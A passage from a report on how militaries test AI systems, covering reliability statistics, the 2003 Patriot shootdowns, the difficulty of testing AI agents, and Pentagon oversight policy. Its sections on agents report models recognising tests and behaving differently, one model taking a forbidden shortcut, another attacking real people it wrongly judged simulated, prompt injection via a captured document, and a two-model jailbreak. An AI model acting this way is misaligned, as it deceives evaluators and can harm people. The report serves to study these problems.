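| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | 27 intercepts in 8 flights | 89% | 69% |

Even the figures for HAVE HEAT may be too high, because neither DefenseScoop nor the manufacturer gives the number of attempts. If the agent tried 40 intercepts and completed 27, its success rate was 68%. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) gives the trial's objective as demonstrating that the aircraft could use real sensor data to inform the AI's behaviour. A few successes are enough to demonstrate that, but the trial wasn't designed to measure reliability.

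The air force has since used AI to fly standard F-16s fitted with a conversion kit, with pilots on board who can take over. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced those flights in July but did not say how many there were. Its programme manager said "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

Percentages without counts are even harder to interpret. In DASH 3, a later trial in the 2025 series, AI tools drew up plans for simulated battles. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48% of people's plans. If 97% means 29 plans out of 30, it supports a reliability of about 85%. If it means 970 out of 1,000, it supports about 96%. Seven teams took part and the 97% is for the best tools, so some of that score may also be luck. The simulation couldn't fully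 include weather, so staff added events such as airfield closures by hand.

### Rare targets

A well-measured error rate can still mislead people about how the system will do in the field. Suppose a large and varied test shows that the drone's detector has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The brigade then flies it over a region where one object in 1,000 is a military vehicle. Out of 100,000 objects, the results would be:

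| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 military vehicles | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 other objects | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or about 9%. On the test pictures described earlier, where one vehicle in five was military, 96% of the same detector's alarms would be real. An analyst who has seen only the test report will trust the alarms far too much at first and, after about ten false alarms for every real one, may start to ignore the system.

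For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to test the system on more than 3,000 different harmless objects without a single false alarm.

A second detector could raise precision from 9% to 90% if it is equally good, makes its mistakes independently, and the analyst sees only the objects that both detectors report. About 90 real vehicles and 10 false alarms would then remain. But if both detectors mistake the same tractors for tanks, the second one doesn't remove those false alarms and only makes the analyst more confident in them.

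### What more trials cannot fix

A test result can mislead when conditions in the field differ from those in the test. Suppose the detector finds 99.9% of vehicles over open farmland but only 60% in snowy villages. If 1% of the test takes place in snowy villages, the overall result is 99.5%. If the brigade then spends 30% of its time in such villages, the detector will find 88% of vehicles. A bigger test with the same mix of conditions would only make the 99.5% estimate more precise.

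Testers can correct for this if they know about the snow. With learned models they often don't know which differences matter, and the Department of Defense warns that results from particular tests of AI are hard to generalise. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) criticises the scale the Pentagon uses to rate a technology's maturity. An AI system can reach level 7 of 9, which means that a prototype works in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

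The formula assumes that failures happen by chance, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. Suppose a model fails in one condition out of 1,000, such as when a tank carries a particular pattern of netting. A test of 299 randomly chosen conditions has only a 26% chance of including that one. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every tank, raising the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%. Red teams look for such patterns too, but the number of random trials doesn't measure how well they searched.

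Browne and Bailey accept that AI may need thousands of simulated sorties for statistical confidence, and they think the effort is worthwhile. But thousands are far too few to show that the worst failures are rare enough. If an army can accept one mistaken attack in 100,000 decisions, it needs about 300,000 trials without a mistaken attack to show that the system is that good.

**Interactions between systems.** A radar, a radio and a transponder may each pass their own tests but fail when combined in a way nobody tested. The number of combinations grows much faster than any test budget, and some occur only in war, when equipment arrives late and allies share the same airspace.

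### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

All of these except the adapting enemy contributed to two shootdowns by Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The software followed criteria that engineers had programmed, so the case is about automation in general rather than machine learning.

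The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. But the units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

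The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not respond. It had passed a check before the engines started, but its power supply most likely failed later, possibly without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified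 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The American investigation placed more of the blame on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder failure for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both explanations can be true, because the transponder failed and the rest of the system depended on it too heavily.

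On 2 April 2003, eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to the Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery made it too. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The operators treated the reports as independent confirmation, but the errors seem to have been related, as when two detectors mistake the same tractor for a tank.

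Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, led a study of the shootdowns for the army. In this account, radar interference had produced a false missile track. Commanders had kept the launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado, to allow a second look before firing. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the Patriot homed in on the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, keeping the launchers on standby, a precaution taken after the first accident, helped to cause the second.

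The Defense Science Board also explained why such rare errors were likely to happen. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the 30 days, compared with nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of chances for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would produce two mistakes on average. Testers would have needed about three million flawless trials to show beforehand that the rate was no higher than that.

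But testing could have helped. The army already had much of the evidence it needed and did not act on it. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley says that similar incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war, and that they still occurred in tests of later software when events departed from the script.

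Such accidents still happen with newer equipment. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The U.S. Navy inquiry partly blamed a lack of integrated training between the ship and the rest of its carrier strike group.

### Ways to manage with fewer live trials

No army can fly three million missions to test a drone, so testers look for other evidence. They commonly use four approaches, each of which helps in some cases.

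A simulator can run 300,000 missions overnight, which makes the number of tests required by the zero-failure formula easier to reach, but all the runs share the same reality gap. If the simulator leaves out glare from wet roads, the extra runs only measure the drone's performance without glare. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called live flights of the X-62A's AI agents critical for this reason. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving there are none, since testers can confirm a failure with a few real flights.

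**Expert judgement and earlier evidence.** Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. The Department of Defense tells them to make the most of all relevant data, including contractors' tests and simulation results. Bayesian statistics is one way to do this. The analyst expresses existing knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible reliability, and updates it after each new trial. For example, if knowledge of an earlier version of the drone counts as much as 200 flawless trials, 99 more flawless trials are enough to show 99% reliability.

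The result then depends on whether the old evidence is really worth 200 trials. It may be if the only change is a new battery, but a retrained model can behave in ways nobody expects. Experts can also share a mistaken opinion. Hawley describes how the US Army, pleased with Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War, came to trust its automatic mode too much. A prior based on that opinion would have made the 2003 system look safer than it was. Analysts should at least publish the result with and without the prior, so readers can tell how much of the claim comes from new trials.

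**Narrowing the operating envelope** reduces the number of trials needed. Showing 99% reliability separately in six kinds of terrain takes 6 × 299 = 1,794 flawless trials. If the brigade needs only two of those terrains, 598 are enough. In a similar spirit, the British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. However, tighter criteria could exclude a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

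Software can enforce some limits. The filter on the X-62A continually calculates whether the aircraft could still turn safely away from the limit, and it takes more control from the pilot as that margin shrinks. Singletary and colleagues support it with a mathematical proof, so their case doesn't rest on 14 test points alone. The flights mainly check that the real aircraft behaves enough like the model in the proof. Together, the proof and flights are stronger evidence than the 81% in the table suggests, but they cover only limits that engineers can write as equations, such as altitude. Nobody has an equation for telling a tank from a tractor that looks like one. The enemy will also try to push the drone out of its approved conditions.

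**Staged fielding.** The army can issue the drone to a few units first, with an analyst checking every report, and expand if it performs well. There is a strong case for doing this with any system. Ten drones each flying two missions a day will complete 600 in a month. If none fails, that supports a reliability of 99.5%, under more realistic conditions than on a test range.

Still, 600 missions have only a 6% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10,000. Every major update also weakens the evidence from earlier missions. Early users meet no enemy in peacetime, and in wartime failures harm the soldiers and civilians around them. The number of missions may rise abruptly when a war starts, as it did over Iraq, so the army can first encounter a one-in-a-million error within weeks of the last successful stage.

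## Why are language models and AI agents harder to test?

The brigade's truck detector only labels pictures, and it stays the same until the developers update it. An agent in a headquarters handles different tasks with different kinds of inputs and outputs, and it can change between updates. Suppose an officer asks one for three ways to cross a river by Thursday. The agent looks up the state of the units, queries weather and intelligence feeds, hands parts of the job to other agents, drafts the options and stores its notes for next time. The testers could not have listed most of those steps when they wrote their test plan.

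Richard and colleagues examined how this affects established test methods in command and control, the work of directing forces, which is also the purpose of the Pentagon's new Agent Network. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

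| Group | What ordinary tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specification | Testers can sort the system's possible behaviour into classes and sample from each |
| Specification | Testers know what kinds of input the system will receive |
| Specification | The set of tools and other systems it connects to is fixed before fielding |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a process that doesn't change |
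| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change to the system |
| Stability | The system keeps the objective that it had when testers designed the test |
| Composition | Testers can infer the behaviour of the whole from tests of the parts |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it |

Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from the characteristics of agents and descriptions of the methods, not from experiments, and their command-and-control examples are hypothetical. They relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Evidence from 2026 on current models, nearly all of it civilian, supports several of their points and complicates one or two.

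### Behaviour that nobody can list in advance

Testers divide the possible cases into classes that the system should treat alike and test a few from each, rather than trying every case. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent recommends how to reassign units during a campaign. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both moves reassign a single unit, so a tester could reasonably put them in the same class and try only the maintenance unit. But moving the screening unit would leave the attacking force unprotected when it is most vulnerable. Even with a complete list of units and data feeds, testers can't list every move that an agent might construct from them.

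Such classes are unreliable even for very simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 136 families of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and asked each question six times. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one question (in 61% to 85% of such families, depending on the model) and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who picked one question at random from a family like this would have missed the fault at least three times in four.

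Inputs are also hard to control, because agents choose many of their own. In another of the scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's shared map and decides which ships and aircraft to query. If it queries different sensors in fog, testers can't easily tell whether a worse map is due to the fog or to the change of sensors. Some of what the agent retrieves may also be hostile. A language model can treat an instruction hidden in a captured document as an order from its user, and checking the document's format won't catch that.

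The list of connected systems can also grow after testing. In the paper's scenario, the certified list of connections becomes outdated when a new ally joins a coalition's network, bringing a system with its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules.

### Results that go out of date

The naval agent also causes a problem at the change of watch, when it gives the relieving officer a current map that includes its own inferences from earlier observations without marking them as inferences. If it inferred on Monday that a silent contact was a fishing boat, the boat may appear as certain on Wednesday's map as one a lookout saw. The agent's memory now affects what it does next, but its software and version number have not changed since it passed its tests, so nothing in current practice would prompt a new test. Wiping the memory would restore the version that the testers examined, but the navy bought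 the agent partly for its ability to retain earlier observations and inferences.

An agent's objectives can also shift without anyone noticing. An agent that coordinates several levels of command may move a unit down its list of priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and its output is the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found several proposed ways to measure this kind of drift, but no accepted one.

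Two military staffs who give the same agent the same problem may get different plans, even if nothing has changed and neither staff has made a mistake. Each step the agent takes depends on the one before it, so a small difference early on can lead to a very different plan. A tester who runs the problem once sees only one possible plan and learns little about how the agent plans in general.

### Errors over many steps

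An agent with a small error rate per step can still fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only about 60% of 50-step tasks. Testers who used ten-step exercises to save time would see it complete about 90% of them and could easily approve it for much longer tasks.

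The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, but real agents do correct some. If this one repaired half its mistakes before they did any harm, it would complete 78% of the 50-step tasks, and if it repaired nine in ten, it would complete 95%. Errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks. In the extreme case, one task in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 have no errors, so the error rate per step is still 1% but the agent completes 99% of the tasks. But an agent may also get worse as its notes pile up. If its success rate per step fell to 98% halfway through, it would complete only 47% of the tasks.

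Testers can avoid these guesses by counting whole tasks. As with the drone's missions, they need 29 flawless runs, each on a different problem, to show that an agent completes at least 90% of its 50-step tasks.

### One right answer and sixteen right answers

Kelly and colleagues measured how much scores fall when a model has to be right every time. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when each had to answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each. Small differences between models also became large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right.

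If the top models' errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the models would have given sixteen correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. The actual rate was much higher because the models failed some questions repeatedly and others never. This pattern mostly helps military testers, because a fault that appears every time is easier to find than one that appears one time in thirty, provided that the test includes the question that triggers it.

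These results probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary work, because the team kept only questions that at least one model from a panel of mostly older ones had got wrong. Individual people scored 91% on the original question in each family. The models also worked without tools and answered in a single turn, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents. Still, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects, so a staff that wants an agent to read maps should test that separately from its skill with text.

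In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may be improving faster, at least on simple questions. Kelly and colleagues' figure for sixteen right answers rose from 50% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

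### Models that recognise tests

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one model often considered that it might be under test. Test results are evidence of how a model will behave in service only if it behaves the same way there as in the test, and a model that can tell the two apart may not. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American ones.

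The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results a lot. In contrast, in a quick experiment by peralice (2026), reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. The experiment used a single artificial task, and the author calls the result tentative. Testers therefore can't correct for differences between tests and real use by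 marking every score down a little.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Armies spend far more time on exercises than on war, and they design their exercises to look real. An agent that has been through many simulated invasions could therefore treat a real one as another exercise.

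### Teams of agents

Engineers normally test a system's parts first and then concentrate on the connections between them. That works when the connections have a written specification, but agents often pass work to each other in ordinary language that one agent composes on the spot and the next has to interpret.

In the paper's planning scenario, one agent plans supplies, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, and a coordinating agent combines their plans. All three plans may be sound but based on different dates or different positions for the same troops. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it arises only when the plans are combined. In an ordinary headquarters, the three staffs would probably catch it by talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

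Combining safe models doesn't always produce a safe system either. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time on its own. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and was not set in a military headquarters, but it gives testers good reason to attack the combined system as well as each model in it.

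Testers also can't rely only on testing whole teams of agents, because teams vary so much from run to run. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reviewed ten recent designs for coordinating agents, and the reported effects of seven were smaller than this variation. A handful of runs would often be too few to show whether a new design was better or worse.

Using models from several suppliers reduces the risk that all the agents fail together, but perhaps by less than buyers hope. In one of Kelly and colleagues' families of questions, 15 of the 18 models, from three rival companies, failed on the same version. A second agent that checks the first may therefore make the same mistake.

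### Supervision

When tests can't rule out a mistake, militaries usually cite the human who approves each recommendation as a safeguard. In the paper's last example, an agent continuously reassigns units, so the number of proposals an officer has to check depends on how fast the agent produces them. The officer may have time to read each one in a quiet week, but in a battle there are more proposals, less time for each, and worse consequences if one is wrong.

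The rate at which officers approve the agent's proposals is hard to interpret, because it rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop reading the proposals. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often officers reject a proposal, and why. Testers could also plant bad proposals, as they would plant errors in the drone's feed.

The paper's review of remedies leaves out supervision, the safeguard that militaries mention most often. To assess it, researchers would need experiments on people, which weren't among the 240 practices. They would also need a stable measure of the agent's performance, because they can't tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how good it is.

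### What testers can do now

Richard and colleagues think the published methods can't support a claim as broad as "this agent is fit for use in a headquarters". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods behind them mature. Some of those methods are ready to use, at least in a simple form.

An army can restrict an agent to one job, such as proposing supply plans for a single division, with a fixed list of tools and sources. This requires a decision and some discipline but no new technology, so an army could do it today. Developers of automated cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, then test it against that declaration. War is harder to describe in advance, so an army can say which job it tested but has no good way yet to measure what share of the possible situations the tests covered.

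**Checks on the whole course of action** catch an agent that reaches a sensible answer by a dangerous route. Testers record every source the agent consulted and every tool it used, then check the sequence. For example, they check whether it looked at the current fuel figures before it proposed the move, and whether it asked for approval before it sent the order. This is practical now for any requirement that testers can express as a rule about the sequence.

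Judging whether the plan was good is much harder. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. In the first set of agent runs graded by experts, no model judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same. An agent's written reasoning can mislead a judge too. In one experiment, changing the reasoning but not the actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore and to sort cases for human review, but not to certify a system, and the evidence they cite supports that.

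**Rules enforced in software** don't depend on the agent's good behaviour, because a separate program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks forbidden actions. For example, it could block the agent from moving a screening unit in the six hours before an attack unless the commander has approved. Simple rules like this are usable now, although researchers have tried them in only a narrow range of conditions. Like the safety filter on the X-62A, they cover only limits that somebody can write down exactly, so they can't enforce an instruction such as "protect the main attack".

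Testers can also **measure variation between runs** now, though this takes extra computing time. They run the same task repeatedly with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and report the spread of results as well as the average. Rabanser and colleagues provide a simple score for each task, (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all ten runs or fails in all ten, because either result is perfectly predictable. Nine successes in ten give 0.64, and five give 0. Because the score measures only consistency, testers should publish it beside the success rate. They can also compare the order of the agent's actions from run to run. Once they know the normal spread, they can recognise a change during use that is too large to be chance.

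An army can set an expiry date on test evidence by stating that a result lapses after three months, or when a new agent joins the team, and naming an officer who must renew or withdraw the approval. But nobody knows whether three months is too long, or how much an agent's behaviour must change before it needs a new test. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue. One of their suggestions is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed, with its original memory, and give it and the agent in service the same sample of live work. If their answers diverge, memory has probably changed the agent in service. Identifying which memory caused the change requires a record of where each memory came from, and few working systems keep such a record.

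### When the model is replaced

All of this takes time, and suppliers replace their models every few months. Browne and Bailey warn that even a narrow military system that was ready when it was fielded can become "un-ready" if developers retrain it. With language models, the supplier may replace the whole model. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out between those dates. They had used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to help choose the questions. Although they worked at Google, they lost access to it before the tests began because the company retired it and redirected requests to its successor. An army that uses a model through a supplier's service could lose the version it is testing in the same way, unless the contract requires the supplier to keep that version running.

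A model's settings affect test results nearly as much as its version does. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for sixteen right answers rose from 35% to 68% when Kelly and colleagues let it reason for longer before answering. If an administrator lowered that setting to save money, the test results would no longer apply, even though the model's name would be the same.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that constant change has made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. They also criticise the Pentagon's requirement to deploy new frontier models within 30 days of release. A staff that repeated a two-day planning exercise with a new model throughout that period would complete 15 runs. If none failed, that would support a reliability of only 82%. Short tasks without people in them are much quicker to repeat, so the deadline favours the tests that are least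 informative about how a headquarters will use the system. Starting before release would help, but according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers are getting far less time with new models than they used to.

When the model changes, testers can reuse the test scenarios and the program that blocks forbidden actions, since that program is separate from the model. They can give the old and new models the same scenarios and spend most of their time on those where the results differ. But they have to measure the variation between runs again. They also need to repeat the tests with operators, who learned when to distrust the old model and may misjudge the new one. This can happen even if the new model performs better on average, because an officer who knew that the old model misread river crossings does not yet know what the new one misreads.

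American regulators let makers of medical devices agree a limited range of future changes in advance, and Richard and colleagues suggest the same for agents. This could work well for a new map format or a small change to the instructions, but it seems unlikely to cover a new model, because nobody could describe beforehand how the model's behaviour would differ. The new model may also start with the old one's memory, including false records such as the fishing boat that nobody saw.

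## What testing do militaries require of themselves, and do they carry it out?

Most of the procedures described so far come from American manuals. Such manuals are effective safeguards only if officials must follow them and people outside the programme can check that they do. The United States publishes more about its testing requirements and whether officials follow them than other large military powers do, which can make it look worse than states that publish almost nothing.

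### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense rewrote in January 2023. It is best known for requiring autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews, but its testing rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour. Any change to the system after its first operational test requires new tests to check that its safety features still work.

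The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases, such as Phalanx, don't need the senior reviews. A December 2024 law requires yearly reports to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, but the department doesn't publish a list of the weapons it has reviewed.

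The rules have a bigger gap for software that recommends targets. The directive covers weapons, and a program that produces a list of targets for an officer isn't a weapon. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational tests of AI could cover such a program, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A language model that helps a headquarters choose targets therefore seems to fall outside both documents.

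*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes a newer instruction that fills part of the gap. Since 8 September 2026, each part of the Pentagon must assess the risks of every AI-enabled capability, verify before deployment that it performs well enough, and monitor it in use. Code written by AI also counts as unverified until somebody has reviewed it. But the instruction doesn't add an independent tester, because the organisations that want the software also set the benchmarks and check whether it meets them.

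In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The 2023 requirements may therefore not be the latest. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update of the definitions. The definitions matter because a weapon that no longer counts as autonomous no longer needs the senior reviews.

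### The office that checks the testers

DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees the services' own test agencies and reports independently on their results. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts, explains how the law gives this arrangement some force. Manufacturers can't take part in the operational tests of their own weapons. DOT&E's reports go directly to the defense secretary and to Congress, and the military can't build more than a first batch, often 10% of the total, until Congress has the report. The secretary can still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress will have the test results.

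On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said some of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

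The order removed more than half of the testing office's civilians, though sources differ on how many it had before. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), which relies on GAO, gives 126 civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, and 30 after it. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), published at the time of the order, gives 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. By January 2026, the office was back up to 45 civilian posts, according to GAO.

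The office also has fewer programmes to watch. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. Some came off the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even so, the workload has risen, from about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cut to nearly four in January 2026.

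Former officials disagree about how much the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office matters. Those quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the services still run the tests. Other former officials, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, accepted that weapons might reach troops faster but feared the loss of independent oversight.

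A year later, GAO had evidence for the second view. The officers who assess individual programmes told its auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract had also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. These are the opinions of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. GAO didn't identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops, as Military Times points out, but a smaller oversight office is also less likely to find one.

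AI programmes are a particular concern. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. Under the 2024 manual, DOT&E approves departures from the AI test procedures only for systems on its oversight list, so once a programme leaves the list, DOT&E no longer decides whether that programme may skip a step.

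Many new programmes are never added to the list. The middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for Pentagon programmes, skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, and its officers told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to put such programmes explicitly under DOT&E's authority.

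### Thirty days to deploy a model

The cuts came before the AI strategy, but the two have a similar purpose. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for military AI, one of three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set an AI-first agenda at wartime speed. The strategy set the 30-day deadline for deploying frontier models and created a Barrier Removal Board. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows AI down, unless it is in a statute.

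The board can't waive the duty to run operational tests on major weapons, because that duty is in statute. In principle, it can waive the AI test manual and Directive 3000.09, which are department policy. In the speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth named test and evaluation among the barriers the department now treats as "operational risks". Neither account of the board gives an example of a test it has waived, so it isn't clear how often it uses this power on testing, if at all.

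Under the strategy, one official now oversees both the staff who write the department's AI test guidance and the barrier-removal team, which can waive it. Hegseth placed the team in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which writes the department's AI policy and its guidance on testing AI, has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), a senior CDAO official says that this change in reporting has let the office work much more quickly, which may well be true.

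Agent Network is one of the strategy's "pace-setting projects", which were supposed to hold their first demonstrations by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. A missed deadline could mean that somebody insisted on proper tests, or just that the software wasn't ready. The manual doesn't cover generative AI, so outsiders can't yet tell what the department's promise to test Agent Network rigorously means in practice.

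NSPM-11 pulls in both directions. It calls for frontier models to be available "without delay", and it makes assurance one of four pillars of policy. Its practical steps on testing are more useful than the general language:

- Within 120 days (by 3 October 2026), the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard TEVV methods for AI in national security, for publication "where appropriate".
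- A plan for more computing power should include a test range for AI, if Congress pays for it.
- No supplier may materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The last of these would help testers whose supplier wants to replace a model halfway through the tests, if the contract also requires that the old version keep running.

Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for not making any office responsible for assurance, not funding the work, and requiring new models within a month. They are partly right. The memorandum names the officials who must write the methods but doesn't name anyone who can stop a model that fails, and it makes the test range depend on future appropriations. The 30-day rule comes from the January strategy, not the memorandum, which calls only for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models.

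### Three people for ten jobs

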